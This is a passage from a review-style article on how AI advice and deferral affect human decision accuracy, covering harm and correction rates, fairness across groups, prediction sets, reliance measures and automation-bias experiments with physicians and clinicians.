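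However, the formal condition in their appendix is weaker. It requires only that the average cost of each option depend on nothing except the evidence and the option chosen. A harm cap satisfies this. If p is the person's overall accuracy, answer j adds P(j is wrong and the person is right | x)/p to the harm rate, and deferring adds nothing. Putting these costs into Charusaie and Samadi's solution and simplifying gives a rule for when to answer j instead of deferring:

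P(j is right and the person is wrong | x) > (1 + k/p) × P(j is wrong and the person is right | x).

The left side is the chance of a correction, and the right side is a multiple of the chance of harm. The number k is zero if the cap does not bind. Otherwise, it is just large enough to keep harm at the cap.

Suppose that for a certain type of scan the AI is right 90% of the time, the doctor is right 85% of the time, and both are right 80% of the time. The AI's answer has a 10% chance of correcting the doctor and a 5% chance of causing an error. With no harm cap, the AI should answer. If the cap requires a correction to be at least three times as likely as an error, the AI should defer, even though it is more accurate than the doctor on these scans.

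To apply this rule, designers need to know how often the AI and the person are both right. If they know only that the AI is right 90% of the time and the doctor 85%, the chance of harm could be anywhere from zero to 10%. Peng and colleagues' no-free-lunch theorem results from the same gap in knowledge.

### Unequal harm and correction across groups of people

An AI can correct errors for one group of people and not another even if it is equally accurate for both. Charusaie and Samadi give an example with two groups in which everyone has a condition, and a doctor and an AI each detect it in half of each group. In the first group they detect it in different people, so the AI can correct all of the doctor's errors, but in the second they detect it in the same people, so the AI can correct none. The best combination of the two finds everyone in the first group and half of the second. The doctor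 and the AI are each fair alone, but any way of choosing between them that finds more than half of all cases is unfair.

The quality of evidence can differ between groups as well. Suppose an AI's signal has d = 1.5 for patients in group A and d = 1.0 for patients in group B, and doctors are right 90% of the time in both. A single threshold of 2.326 keeps the harm rate at 1% in both groups, but it gives group A a correction rate of 20% and group B only 9%. The table compares this with two ways of equalizing the correction rates. Net changes are in right answers per 1,000 cases.

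| Policy | Harm and correction rates, A | Net change, A | Harm and correction rates, B | Net change, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same 1% harm cap | 1%, 20% | +11 | 1%, 9% | 0 |
| More corrections for B | 1%, 20% | +11 | 3.4%, 20% | −10 |
| Fewer corrections for A | 0.2%, 9% | +7 | 1%, 9% | 0 |

Raising group B's correction rate to 20% requires a harm rate of 3.4%, which leaves its patients with fewer correct diagnoses than they would get with no AI. Lowering group A's correction rate to 9% does not help group B. Even the most accurate threshold for group B gains only about one correct diagnosis per 1,000 cases. To benefit as much as group A, group B needs better evidence, such as more complete records or a test that works better for its patients.

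### Unequal benefit from prediction sets

An experiment with prediction sets found that equalising a statistical guarantee can make the benefits less equal. Cresswell, Kumar and colleagues (2024), in *Conformal Prediction Sets Can Cause Disparate Impact*, recruited 600 people for three tasks: judging someone's occupation from a photograph, judging it from a short biography, and judging emotion from a voice recording. Some participants worked without help. Others saw lists based on one cutoff for everyone, or lists with a separate cutoff for each group, which gave all groups roughly the same coverage. (A fourth set of participants saw lists built by another method.)

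The table shows the odds of a right answer with the lists, divided by the odds without them. A value above 1 means the lists helped.

| Task | Group shown or heard | One cutoff | Separate cutoffs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Photographs | Younger people | 1.34 | 1.37 |
| Photographs | Older people | 1.08 | 0.91 |
| Biographies | Women | 1.46 | 1.91 |
| Biographies | Men | 1.63 | 1.44 |
| Voices | Women | 1.34 | 1.43 |
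| Voices | Men | 1.36 | 1.12 |

In all three tasks, the benefit was less equal with separate cutoffs. For photographs of older people, participants seemed to do worse with the lists than without them, though this could be due to chance. Cresswell and colleagues attribute the pattern to list length. Some groups were harder for the AI to classify, so they needed longer lists to reach the same coverage, and longer lists are less useful. For photographs, separate cutoffs reduced the largest coverage gap between age groups from 11.4 to 2.6 percentage points, but increased the largest gap in average list length from 0.75 to 3.16 items.

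Like other net changes, these figures do not separate harm from correction.

Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Procedure*, tested more ways of building lists, with AI models in place of human participants. Across four tasks, methods that gave groups lists of similar length tended to benefit them more equally, while methods that equalised coverage tended to benefit them less equally. The models only roughly reproduced the results of the human experiment. Separate cutoffs were less fair in both, but by different amounts. In the voice task, for instance, one group's gain in odds exceeded the other's by 28% among people and 79% among the models.

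A method that limits list length gave the most equal benefits in two of the tasks, but it improved accuracy less than the other methods in every task. Using separate cutoffs for different kinds of answer, rather than for different groups of people, was a better compromise. It usually kept the benefits fairly equal and helped the models more.

### How much accuracy does fairness cost?

Greater equality doesn't always require a large loss of accuracy. *Empirical observation of negligible fairness-accuracy trade-offs in machine learning for public policy* (Rodolfa, Lamba and Ghani, 2020) examined four settings in which an organisation can help only a limited number of people or projects. Three came from work with public agencies: mental health outreach to people at risk of jail in Kansas, housing inspections in California, and support for students at risk of dropping out in El Salvador. The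 fourth used public data on teachers' requests for classroom funding.

The measure of fairness was whether a programme reached the same share of people in need in each group. Before any adjustment, the models for mental health outreach were about 50% more likely to reach a white person in need than a non-white person in need. The disparity among students was as large as 250%. Setting a separate threshold for each group greatly reduced the disparities, and the share of selected cases that needed help changed by less than one percentage point in all four settings.

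A likely reason is that cases near a cutoff have similar probabilities of needing help, so swapping some for others reduces accuracy only slightly. Similarly, in the earlier example, moving from the most accurate threshold to a 1% harm cap lost only 0.3 right answers per 1,000. Rodolfa and colleagues' result is most relevant to an AI that selects a fixed number of cases for a second opinion. A hospital might be able to review the same share of doctors' errors in each group without wasting many more reviews. But the result does not show that an AI with weak evidence about one group can correct more of that group's errors without causing more harm.

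However, group-specific thresholds do not always make outcomes more equal. *When Post-Processing Fairness Constraints Help and When They Harm* (Narla, 2026) tested a widely used tool for setting them in eight evaluations, in areas such as lending, healthcare and criminal justice. The tool narrowed the gap between groups in 9 of the 14 combinations of model and dataset where the gap was initially large, but widened it in 3 of the 4 where it was small.

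These results are compatible with Rodolfa and colleagues', because they concern how often the tool narrowed the gap, not how much accuracy it lost. The goals also differed, since one of Narla's two fairness goals was to select an equal share of each group, whereas Rodolfa and colleagues aimed to reach an equal share of the people in need in each group.

In the five combinations where a large gap did not narrow, it did narrow when Narla either excluded very small groups or set the thresholds with data that the model had not seen in training. Part of the apparent failure therefore came from too little suitable data. Separate harm caps could fail for the same reason. A reliable 1% cap requires, for each group, at least 299 past cases that people got right without the AI.

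## Can we count the errors an AI causes and the errors it corrects?

Suppose a hospital randomly assigns its doctors to work with or without an AI. Doctors without it diagnose 80% of cases correctly, and doctors with it diagnose 85% correctly. The trial shows that the AI raised accuracy by 5 percentage points, but not how many errors it caused or how many it corrected. Each doctor gave only one answer per case, so nobody knows what they would have answered in the other group.

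The averages do set limits. Doctors with the AI are wrong in 15% of cases, so it can't have spoiled more than 15%, and it may have spoiled none. Repaired answers must outnumber spoiled ones by 5 points, so they make up between 5% and 20% of cases. As rates, harm could be anywhere from 0% to 19% and correction anywhere from 25% to 100%. In general, if accuracy is a without the AI and b with it,

max(0, a − b) ≤ share of cases spoiled ≤ min(a, 1 − b).

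### What a randomised trial can reveal

A bigger trial would not narrow these limits. In *What's the Harm?*, Kallus (2022) studied the same problem for treatments of any kind. He proved that even unlimited data can't determine the share of people who do worse because of a treatment, which he calls the "fraction negatively affected". The exceptions are special cases where either the outcome with the treatment or the outcome without it is fully predictable. For example, if doctors working alone never misread a certain kind of scan, every misreading with the AI is an error the AI caused.

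Dividing cases into types can greatly narrow the range. Suppose each arm of the hospital's trial had 1,000 cases, 800 routine and 200 difficult.

| Type of case | Right without the AI | Right with the AI | Spoiled | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routine (800) | 780 | 740 | 40 to 60 | 0 to 20 |
| Difficult (200) | 20 | 110 | 0 to 20 | 90 to 110 |
| All (1,000) | 800 | 850 | 40 to 80 | 90 to 130 |

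The overall accuracies are still 80% and 85%, but the harm rate must now lie between 5% and 10%, and the correction rate between 45% and 65%. The breakdown also suggests a better policy. If doctors used the AI only for difficult cases, they would get 890 cases right, and the AI would spoil at most 20 answers and possibly none. (These figures ignore sampling error, for which Kallus provides confidence intervals.)

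Some statisticians doubt that we should choose between treatments by counting the people each one harms. Sawant and Stensrud (2025), in *Counterfactual Harm*, show that such counts can rank treatments in a circle. In their invented example, at least half of tuberculosis patients do better with strong antibiotics than with no treatment, and at least half do better with weak antibiotics than with strong ones. Yet at least two-thirds do better with no treatment than with weak antibiotics. Sawant and Stensrud prefer to compare average outcomes, which a trial can measure, with each outcome weighted by how good or bad it is.

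The circle depends on having several grades of outcome. When answers are simply right or wrong, an AI raises accuracy exactly when it repairs more answers than it spoils, and ranking options by accuracy can't produce a circle. But a hospital can't tell from a comparison of averages whether it is keeping to a harm cap, because it needs to know how many right answers the AI spoiled.

### Asking for an answer before and after

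To observe both the errors an AI causes and those it corrects, researchers usually ask each person for an answer, show them the AI's advice, and let them revise. Of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used this design and 4 showed the advice from the start (some did both). Researchers can count both kinds of error from the records of such an experiment, even if the paper reports only averages, as Goh and colleagues' study of chest pain did.

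But asking people for their own answer first may change how they use the AI's advice. Someone who has committed to an answer may defend it, and someone who would have copied the AI has to think about the case. Guo, Wu and colleagues (2024) found signs that answering first has an effect in *A Decision Theoretic Framework for Measuring AI Reliance*, which reanalyses an experiment by Fogliato, Chouldechova and Lipton. Participants predicted whether defendants would be rearrested, and some had to answer before seeing the AI's prediction. The original researchers found no clear difference in accuracy between the two groups. Guo and colleagues found that those who answered first came closer to following the AI's advice the ideal number of times, but were slightly worse at choosing when to follow it.

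Counts from a before-and-after experiment therefore apply most safely to systems that also ask people for an answer before showing advice. A researcher could check whether the counts apply more widely by adding a group that sees the advice immediately and a group that never sees it. If accuracy differs between the two groups that see advice, the counts don't carry over, but equal accuracy wouldn't prove that they do, because Fogliato and colleagues' two groups used the advice differently and were still about equally accurate.

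People also change their minds without advice. A control group that answers twice without AI would show how many changes to expect anyway. The control group matters more when the second answer comes three months after the first, as in the ear study, than when it comes within seconds.

These counts may also be of little use for estimating how often a specialist would abandon a correct diagnosis, because the participants were lay people in 20 of the 22 experiments, and 7 experiments used a simulated AI.

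### Measures of reliance

A person's initial answer, the AI's advice and the person's final answer can each be right or wrong, which gives eight possible sequences. The table shows how three approaches classify them. The last two columns follow Raees and Papangelis's summary of the field.

| Before | AI | After | Effect on the answer | Traditional label | Schemmer and colleagues' label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
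| Right | Right | Right | Kept | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Right | Wrong | Harm | Under-reliance | Not counted |
| Right | Wrong | Right | Kept | Appropriate reliance | Correct self-reliance |
| Right | Wrong | Wrong | Harm | Over-reliance | Incorrect AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Right | Correction | Appropriate reliance | Correct AI reliance |
| Wrong | Right | Wrong | Missed correction | Under-reliance | Incorrect self-reliance |
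| Wrong | Wrong | Right | Correction | Appropriate reliance | Not counted |
| Wrong | Wrong | Wrong | Missed correction | Over-reliance | Not counted |

The traditional labels depend only on the advice and the final answer. They therefore class a person whom the AI talked out of a right answer with one who was wrong all along, since both end up agreeing with wrong advice. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, argue that this difference matters ethically, and they use the first answer to separate the two. They propose a pair of measures:

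- relative AI reliance is the share of cases in which the person switches to the right answer, among those where they were wrong and the AI was right;
- relative self-reliance is the share in which the person keeps the right answer, among those where they were right and the AI was wrong.

They leave out cases in which the person and the AI agree at first, because nobody can tell whose judgment the person then relied on. They therefore also miss any harm that occurs when the advice was right. Another approach, which Raees and Papangelis call the dominance view, labels each of the eight sequences as beneficial or detrimental, so harm and correction can be read directly from the labels. Only 2 of the 22 experiments used it.

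Using two measures helps because a change to the system can raise one and lower the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples were associated with higher relative AI reliance than explanations based only on features, but with lower relative self-reliance than designs without examples.

Like the similar ratios in *Measuring Human Resilience to Unreliable AI Assistance*, these measures leave out how often the AI is right, which harm and correction rates also depend on. If people never change their answers when the AI agrees with them,

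harm rate = share of the person's right answers on which the AI is wrong × (1 − relative self-reliance),

correction rate = share of the person's wrong answers on which the AI is right × relative AI reliance.

Schemmer and colleagues asked 200 people to judge whether hotel reviews were genuine or fake. Their AI was 86% accurate, but they chose each person's 16 reviews so that it was wrong on half. In the group that saw advice without explanations, relative AI reliance was 30% and relative self-reliance was 72%. If the AI was wrong equally often whether people's own answers were right or wrong, those figures imply a harm rate of 14% and a correction rate of 15%. People were right 55.5% of the time alone, so accuracy should have fallen by about 1.2 percentage points with advice. It fell by 1.6.

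If the AI had been right on 86% of the reviews and people had reacted the same way, the harm rate would have been 4% and the correction rate 25%, for a gain of about 9 points. An experiment that includes many wrong recommendations is useful for studying how people respond to them, but it exaggerates the harm a deployed system would do. *AI Reliance and Decision Quality* makes the related point that researchers often conflate how people rely on an AI with how good their decisions are.

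Guo and colleagues object to judging reliance by whether the advice turned out to be right. Following an AI that was 90% likely to be right is sensible even on the occasion when it is wrong. Their framework compares people with an ideal decision-maker who knows how likely the person and the AI each are to be right, given everything visible about the case. It divides the person's shortfall into two parts:

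- reliance loss comes from following the AI too often or too rarely;
- discrimination loss comes from following it in the wrong cases.

Suppose a person and an AI disagree on 100 yes-or-no cases. The evidence favours the AI in 60 of them, and the AI is right in 48 of those. The evidence favours the person in the other 40, and the person is right in 28 of those.

| When the person follows the AI | Corrected | Spoiled | Right in total |
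|---|---|---|---|
| In the 60 cases that favour it | 48 | 12 | 76 |
| In those 60 and 20 others | 54 | 26 | 68 |
| In 80 cases picked at random | 48 | 32 | 56 |

Someone who follows the AI in 80 random cases gets 20 fewer answers right than the ideal decision-maker. Eight of those are reliance loss, because even the best choice of 80 cases would give only 68 right answers. The other 12 are discrimination loss. (Guo and colleagues divide both figures by 16, the most that combining the two judgments could add to always following the AI.)

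This division fits the idea of a frontier. The top two rows lie on the frontier, and moving between them trades harm against correction. The bottom row lies below it because it has as many corrections as the top row but 20 more spoiled answers. Reliance loss comes from choosing the wrong point on the frontier, and discrimination loss comes from falling short of it.

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues with law school admission questions, and found that nearly all of the shortfall was discrimination loss. Bansal and colleagues had suspected over-reliance. Telling participants to trust the AI less would have done little good, but helping them see which recommendations were doubtful could have reduced both kinds of error. The size of the shortfall is uncertain because the main calculation assumes that an ideal decision-maker could have foreseen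 the observed results. A more cautious calculation led to the same conclusions.

### Estimating harm before anyone uses the system

Both experimental designs expose people to the AI before anyone knows how much harm it does. Straitouri and colleagues found a way to estimate harm using only the answers people give without the AI's help. Their method applies to systems in which the AI lists possible answers and the person must choose one of them.

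The AI gives each answer a score between 0 and 1. The list contains the top-scoring answer and every other answer that scores at least 1 − λ, where the designer chooses λ. At λ = 0 the list has one answer, so the AI decides. At λ = 1 it has every answer, so the person decides as if alone.

Whether the list harms a person who was right alone depends on what they would have answered with it. Straitouri and colleagues define this answer with a structural causal model, a set of equations in which the person's answer depends on the case, the list and everything particular to that person. Changing the list while holding the rest fixed gives the answer they would have chosen. An earlier definition by Richens and colleagues starts with decisions made with the AI and compares them with those the person would have made alone. Estimating harm under that definition requires deploying the system, which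 could cause the harm.

Part of the harm is easy to count, because a list that omits the right answer harms everyone who would have answered correctly without it. A list might also mislead someone when it includes the right answer, and that harm is harder to count. Straitouri and colleagues offer two assumptions about this second kind of harm.

**Counterfactual monotonicity** says that a person who picks the right answer from a longer list would also pick it from any shorter list that still includes it. Harm then occurs only when the list omits the right answer, so

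share of cases harmed = P(person right alone and list omits the right answer).

A designer can calculate how many errors an AI's lists would cause by checking, in past cases with known answers, which of people's right answers the lists would have left out. If a trial then measures accuracy with the lists, the designer can also calculate how many errors they correct. For example, if accuracy rises from 77% to 88% and the lists cause errors in 1% of all cases, they must correct errors in 12%. Since people got 23% of cases wrong without the lists, the correction rate is 52%.

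The assumption is plausible but could fail. A doctor who would pick pneumonia from a list of 16 diseases might compare more carefully when shown only pneumonia and one close rival, and pick the rival. No experiment can rule this out, because nobody can make the same decision twice in exactly the same circumstances.

**Interventional monotonicity** is weaker. It says that, for a given case, people are at least as likely to be right with the shorter list as with the longer one, provided both include the right answer. It concerns averages, so an experiment can test it. However, it gives only a range for harm:

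The share of cases harmed is at least the probability that a person would be right alone and the list omits the right answer. It is at most that probability plus the probability that the person would be wrong alone and the list includes the right answer.

To see where the extra term comes from, suppose that 30% of doctors misread a scan without the list, and that the list includes the right diagnosis. Under the weaker assumption, at most 30% misread the scan with the list. But those could all be doctors who were right without it, so the harm on this scan could be anywhere from 0% to 30%.

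The upper limit on harm can be very loose. At λ = 1 the list excludes nothing, so it can't cause harm, yet the limit equals the person's whole error rate. Kallus's reasoning would tighten the limit for hard cases. If 90% of doctors misread a scan without the list, only 10% read it correctly, so the list can harm at most 10%.

### Keeping harm under a cap

To choose λ, Straitouri and colleagues use conformal risk control, an extension of conformal prediction that limits the average of a chosen kind of loss instead of coverage. The designer takes n past cases and, for each setting, counts the number k in which the person was right and the list would have omitted the right answer. Under counterfactual monotonicity, the smallest safe λ is the lowest one for which

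(k + 1)/(n + 1) ≤ α,

where α is the largest acceptable share of all cases harmed. Adding 1 to k treats the next case as if it were harmful, which allows for the chance that the sample was lucky. With a 1% cap and 120 cases, the lists may not omit a single right answer that people gave. With 600 cases they may omit five. As with ordinary conformal prediction, the guarantee holds only on average.

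Every higher λ is also safe because longer lists omit fewer right answers, and the designer can pick the most accurate safe setting. Under the weaker assumption, the designer divides the cap between the two terms of the upper limit. Longer lists reduce the first term but increase the second, so the safe settings have a maximum as well as a minimum, and it's possible that no setting is safe.

### Results on noisy photographs

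Straitouri and colleagues tested the method with five image classifiers at three noise levels on ImageNet16H, the set of noisy photographs that Noorani and colleagues also used. At the highest noise level, people working alone were right 77.1% of the time, and the classifiers' accuracy ranged from 69% to 85%. Because the cap is a share of all cases, a 1% cap at this noise level means a harm rate of at most 1.3%, and a 5% cap means at most 6.5%.

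Every setting below λ = 1 caused some harm, whichever classifier made the lists. The guarantee that harm stays below a cap depends on monotonicity, but this result doesn't, because it is based only on a count of right answers that the lists left out.

With harm capped at 1%, the method excluded the most accurate settings for the noisiest photographs. Straitouri and colleagues conclude that there is a trade-off between accuracy and harm, but the results in their appendix suggest that it was mild. The most accurate settings caused harm close to 1%, and the method allowed them more often when it had 360 or 600 photographs to learn from instead of 120. Some of the accuracy that seemed to be lost because of the cap was therefore lost because of limited data. The trade-off was minimal on the two less noisy sets, where people working alone were right 86% and 90% of the time.

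Reducing harm also conflicts with raising accuracy in only part of the range of settings. At λ = 0, accuracy is the classifier's own, which for GoogLeNet was 72%, lower than people achieved alone. Lengthening the lists from there to the most accurate setting reduced harm and raised accuracy. Beyond that setting, reducing harm further lowered accuracy.

The harm estimates came from real unaided answers, but the accuracy figures came from a statistical model of people's choices. To check the model, Straitouri and colleagues used a second dataset, in which 2,751 people made a total of 194,407 choices from such lists. Real and predicted accuracy differed somewhat but followed the same trend, and the trade-off appeared in both.

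### How well do the assumptions hold?

Straitouri and colleagues also used the second dataset to test interventional monotonicity. They grouped photographs by content and difficulty, and compared accuracy across lists of different lengths that all included the right answer. People did better with shorter lists unless the task was very easy. There were too few answers to test individual photographs, so the assumption could still fail for some of them. Counterfactual monotonicity implies interventional monotonicity, so if people had done worse with shorter lists, both would have been false.

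Relying only on the weaker assumption makes it harder to show that harm is low. For the noisiest photographs and lists from the classifier VGG19, the upper limit on harm was about 23% of all cases at every setting. A hospital that accepted only assumptions an experiment can test could not have shown that those lists kept harm to 20% of cases or less.

Straitouri and colleagues acknowledge other limits. Their method assumes that future cases resemble past ones and that the recorded right answers contain no mistakes. It treats all errors as equally harmful, and a cap on average harm may hide large differences between demographic groups. All their evidence comes from one collection of photographs. They also suggest that lists might cause less harm if they accounted for how similar people's mistakes are to the AI's. Noorani and colleagues' lists move in that direction by starting from the person's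 own proposal.

Hospitals can't run a new trial every time a developer updates a model. In a later study that uses related assumptions, *Bounding the Causal Impact of ML-assisted Decision-Making via Counterfactual Correctness*, Zhang, Skalnes and colleagues (2026) use a trial of older models to set bounds on a new model's effect. They assume that a correct prediction never leads to a worse outcome than an incorrect one would have. Researchers can test this by finding cases where two models in the trial disagreed and one was right. If patients did better on average with the model that was wrong, the assumption is false. Passing the test doesn't prove the assumption true, because an average can hide individual exceptions and a future model may behave differently.

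Zhang and colleagues also assume that people trust a more accurate model more, so its correct predictions help more and its incorrect ones do more harm. They demonstrated the method only in a partly simulated study. If they are right about trust, a hospital can't estimate an updated AI's harm rate just by counting its mistakes, because doctors may be more likely to follow each remaining mistake than they were with the old model.

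## How do people's reactions to AI advice change the trade-off?

An AI that only gives advice can't spoil or correct a person's answer unless the person acts on the advice. The designer can control how often wrong advice reaches people who were right, but not how often they follow it. Two doctors who see the same advice about the same patients can therefore have different harm and correction rates.

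### Following rates

In the formulas based on Schemmer and colleagues' measures of reliance, the harm rate is proportional to how often people who were initially right follow wrong advice, and the correction rate is proportional to how often people who were initially wrong follow right advice.

Suppose a person is right in 800 of 1,000 cases. The AI gives wrong advice on 80 of those 800 and right advice on 120 of the other 200, so its accuracy is 84%.

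| Follows right advice | Follows wrong advice | Correction rate | Harm rate | Net change per 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 30% | 5% | +20 |
| 80% | 80% | 48% | 8% | +32 |
| 80% | 40% | 48% | 4% | +64 |

In the middle row, the person trusts all advice more than in the top row, whether it is good or bad, so they correct more errors but also lose more right answers. In the bottom row, the person has become better at telling good advice from bad, so they correct more errors than in the top row and lose fewer right answers.

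For someone who follows all advice equally often, at a rate f, the formulas reduce to

change in accuracy = f × (AI's accuracy − person's accuracy).

Such a person gains only if the AI is more accurate than they are, and they can never outperform it. The person in the bottom row reaches 86.4%, which is better than the person or the AI achieves alone.

Most people find some advice more plausible than other advice, and follow it when it seems plausible enough. The rates at which they follow correct and incorrect advice then trace a curve like the ROC curve of an AI that decides when to overrule people. As people trust the AI more, they move along the curve and follow more advice of both kinds. If they get better at telling correct advice from incorrect advice, the whole curve rises.

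The same people can show both under-reliance and automation bias, the tendency to accept automated recommendations despite contrary evidence. Automation bias appears here as a high rate of following wrong advice, and under-reliance as a low rate of following right advice.

### Physicians with right and wrong advice

*Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026) measured both following rates among 46 physicians working in dermatology. Each physician answered 16 multiple-choice questions. After each answer, they saw the choice of an AI called CORA and the passages it cited from medical guidelines and a textbook. They rated whether each passage supported CORA's choice, then kept or changed their own answer.

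The physicians corrected 110 of their 215 wrong answers and changed 23 of their 521 right answers to wrong ones. That is a correction rate of 51% and a harm rate of 4.4%. CORA had offered the right answer in 171 of the 215 cases, so they followed right advice 64% of the time. It had given wrong advice on 48 of the 521, and they abandoned their right answer in 17 of those, or 35%. (In the other six spoiled cases, CORA had agreed with the physician's original answer.)

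The published counts imply that copying CORA every time would have raised the correction rate to 80%, the harm rate to 9.2%, and accuracy from 82.6% to 87.5%. A hospital that cared only about accuracy would therefore want these physicians to trust CORA more, but one that capped the harm rate at 5% could not allow much more trust unless the physicians also got better at spotting CORA's mistakes.

The citations were supposed to help with that. The table shows how often physicians changed their answers when only they had been right and when only CORA had been right.

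| Physician's view of the citations | Adopted CORA's right answer | Abandoned their own right answer |
|---|---|---|
| At least one supports CORA | 93 of 121 (77%) | 15 of 23 (65%) |
| None supports CORA | 17 of 50 (34%) | 2 of 25 (8%) |

When physicians thought a citation supported CORA's advice, they followed right advice more often and wrong advice much more often. Apparent support therefore worked largely like a rise in trust, although it did carry some information about whether CORA was right. On questions that three physicians rated, CORA was right 93% of the time when most of them saw support and 66% of the time otherwise. But once a physician believed a citation supported CORA, they could barely tell its right answers from its wrong ones.

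CORA was right in 50 of the 75 disputes where its advice seemed unsupported, so dismissing that advice also did harm. It preserved 23 right answers but left 33 errors uncorrected.

Nobody varied the citations at random, and the physicians rated them after seeing CORA's answer. Physicians who already found the answer convincing may have been more likely to think the citations supported it. The 65% figure is also based on only 23 decisions. Chanda and colleagues suggest testing displays that show whether a source proves the answer or only covers the same subject. If such a display made people doubt only the wrong answers, it would reduce harm without losing corrections.

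### What a contrast between good and bad advice measures

A randomised trial can establish that wrong advice lowers performance, but it needs a group without AI to show how much of the loss is harm compared with having no AI. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* describes a 2025 trial with 44 physicians in Pakistan, all of whom had completed 20 hours of training on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from GPT-4o if they wished. For half the physicians, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations.

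Physicians given error-free AI advice named the right diagnosis first in 90.5% of cases, compared with 76.1% for those given some flawed advice. The gap was 18 percentage points after adjustment. If it arose entirely in the three cases with planted errors, accuracy in those cases was roughly 29 to 37 points lower, depending on whether the unadjusted or adjusted gap is used. About 70% of physicians in both groups chose to consult the AI, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

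These gaps are not harm rates. If p is a person's accuracy alone,

accuracy with right advice − accuracy with wrong advice = (1 − p) × following rate for right advice + p × following rate for wrong advice.

The first term on the right is the gain from good advice, and the second is the harm. The trial can't separate them because it had no group without AI. Its result is still a concern for designers, because training and free choice did not stop flawed advice from lowering performance.

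The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an earlier experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that has the same problem. Twenty-seven radiologists rated mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists' accuracy was 80% with correct suggestions and 20% with wrong ones. For very experienced radiologists, it was 82% and 46%.

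Experience made little difference to radiologists' accuracy when the AI's suggestions were right, but a large difference when they were wrong. Experienced radiologists could have been better at telling right suggestions from wrong ones. They would also presumably have read more of the mammograms correctly on their own, so they could have scored higher with wrong suggestions even if they were no better at resisting them.

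In *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, Shaw and Nave (2026) had participants solve reasoning problems either without AI or with an optional chatbot, whose accuracy the researchers controlled through hidden instructions. Compared with participants who had no AI, those with the chatbot were 25 percentage points more accurate when it was right and 15 points less accurate when it was wrong. A little over a third of that 40-point gap was therefore a loss relative to working alone.

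### Better judgment or less trust?

A warning that makes people reject more wrong advice may also make them reject more right advice. An experiment has to include both kinds of advice to show whether this happens.

In Shaw and Nave's third experiment, half of the 450 participants received 20 cents for each right answer and learned immediately whether they had been right. According to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*, these participants rejected wrong advice 42% of the time, compared with 20% for the others. Shaw and Nave also report that the gains from incentives were larger when the chatbot was accurate. General distrust would not have had this effect, so participants seem to have become more discerning. It is unclear whether the money or the feedback was responsible, because the same people got both. Few doctors get such immediate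 feedback on their diagnoses.

A second set of experiments used advice that was almost always wrong. In *AI advice suppresses people's willingness to say "I don't know"*, Marcoccia, Quattrociocchi and Capraro (2026) asked 3,132 people about small visual details in films, such as the colour of a team's uniform, choosing questions that the language model Step 3.5 Flash nearly always got wrong. Participants could decline to answer any question.

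In the last of the five experiments, the AI's answer appeared automatically. Some participants gained 10 cents for each right answer and lost 10 cents for each wrong one.

| Condition | Declined to answer | Right | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI, no payment | 35% | 27% | 38% |
| AI, no payment | 1% | 7% | 92% |
| No AI, payment | 39% | 27% | 34% |
| AI, payment | 7% | 14% | 79% |

Without payment, the AI's advice raised the share of wrong answers by 54 percentage points. About 20 points came from a fall in right answers. The other 34, which the harm rate doesn't include, came from people who would otherwise have declined to answer. If "I don't know" counts as a failure to give the right answer, replacing it with a wrong answer counts only as a missed correction. But someone who knows they don't know the answer can look it up or ask a colleague. In a separate experiment, average confidence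 rose from 30 to 76 on a 100-point scale when people could consult the AI, so they had less reason to check.

Across the conditions with no payment, people answered correctly 27.5% of the time without AI and 9.2% with it. For accuracy to fall that far, the AI must have spoiled at least about two-thirds of the answers people would have got right without it. This shows how far people will follow bad advice, but it doesn't measure how much harm a typical AI does, since Marcoccia and colleagues found that several stronger models often answered all but the hardest question correctly.

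Payment roughly doubled the share of right answers among people with AI. In two experiments where consulting the AI was optional, payment also made people consult it less often, for example 4.5 times instead of 5.3 across six questions. But the advice was nearly always wrong, so even distrusting all of it would have improved their accuracy. With a more accurate AI, the same caution might have made them miss corrections.

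### What people do when the AI stays silent

Calculations about abstention usually assume that a person who gets no advice decides exactly as they would alone. *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2025) tested this assumption with 259 US clinicians. The clinicians used records of patients with acute respiratory failure to decide whether to give the standard treatments for pneumonia, heart failure and chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, which can cause the failure alone or in combination.

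Each clinician treated three patients without AI and then six with it. The researchers randomly assigned 125 clinicians to see all of the AI's predictions. For the other 134, the AI withheld predictions that were likely to mislead and displayed the message "the model defers to you". These clinicians first had to confirm that a withheld prediction did not indicate whether the patient had the condition.

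The results below cover only the conditions for which the AI's prediction was wrong or nearly always wrong. A false positive means giving an unnecessary treatment, and a false negative means not giving a needed one.

| | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinician alone | 62% | 40% | 31% |
| Misleading predictions shown | 50% | 55% | 41% |
| Misleading predictions withheld | 55% | 41% | 42% |

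Showing clinicians the predictions reduced their accuracy by 12 percentage points. If nothing else changed between the earlier and later cases, the predictions led them to get wrong at least 19% of the decisions they would otherwise have got right. Withholding the predictions recovered 5 of the 12 points. The remaining 7-point shortfall was not statistically significant, but the rise in false negatives was.

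Withholding removed the extra unnecessary treatments but did not reduce the missed ones. Jabbour and colleagues suggest that clinicians may have read the lack of AI output as a sign that the condition was absent, even though they had confirmed that it was not such a sign. Alternatively, the diagnoses still on the screen may have come to mind more easily and made clinicians less likely to consider the others. Fatigue or some other drift could also explain some of the increase in false negatives, because the cases without AI always came first and false negatives later rose by about the same amount in both groups.

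Familiarity with decision-support tools may help. Clinicians who had used them before had a false negative rate of 35% when working alone and 37% when the AI withheld predictions. Among the other clinicians, the rate rose from 30% to 43%. But the experienced users were also older and more often physicians, and the study was too small to test the difference between the groups.

Silence therefore needs its own term in the formula:

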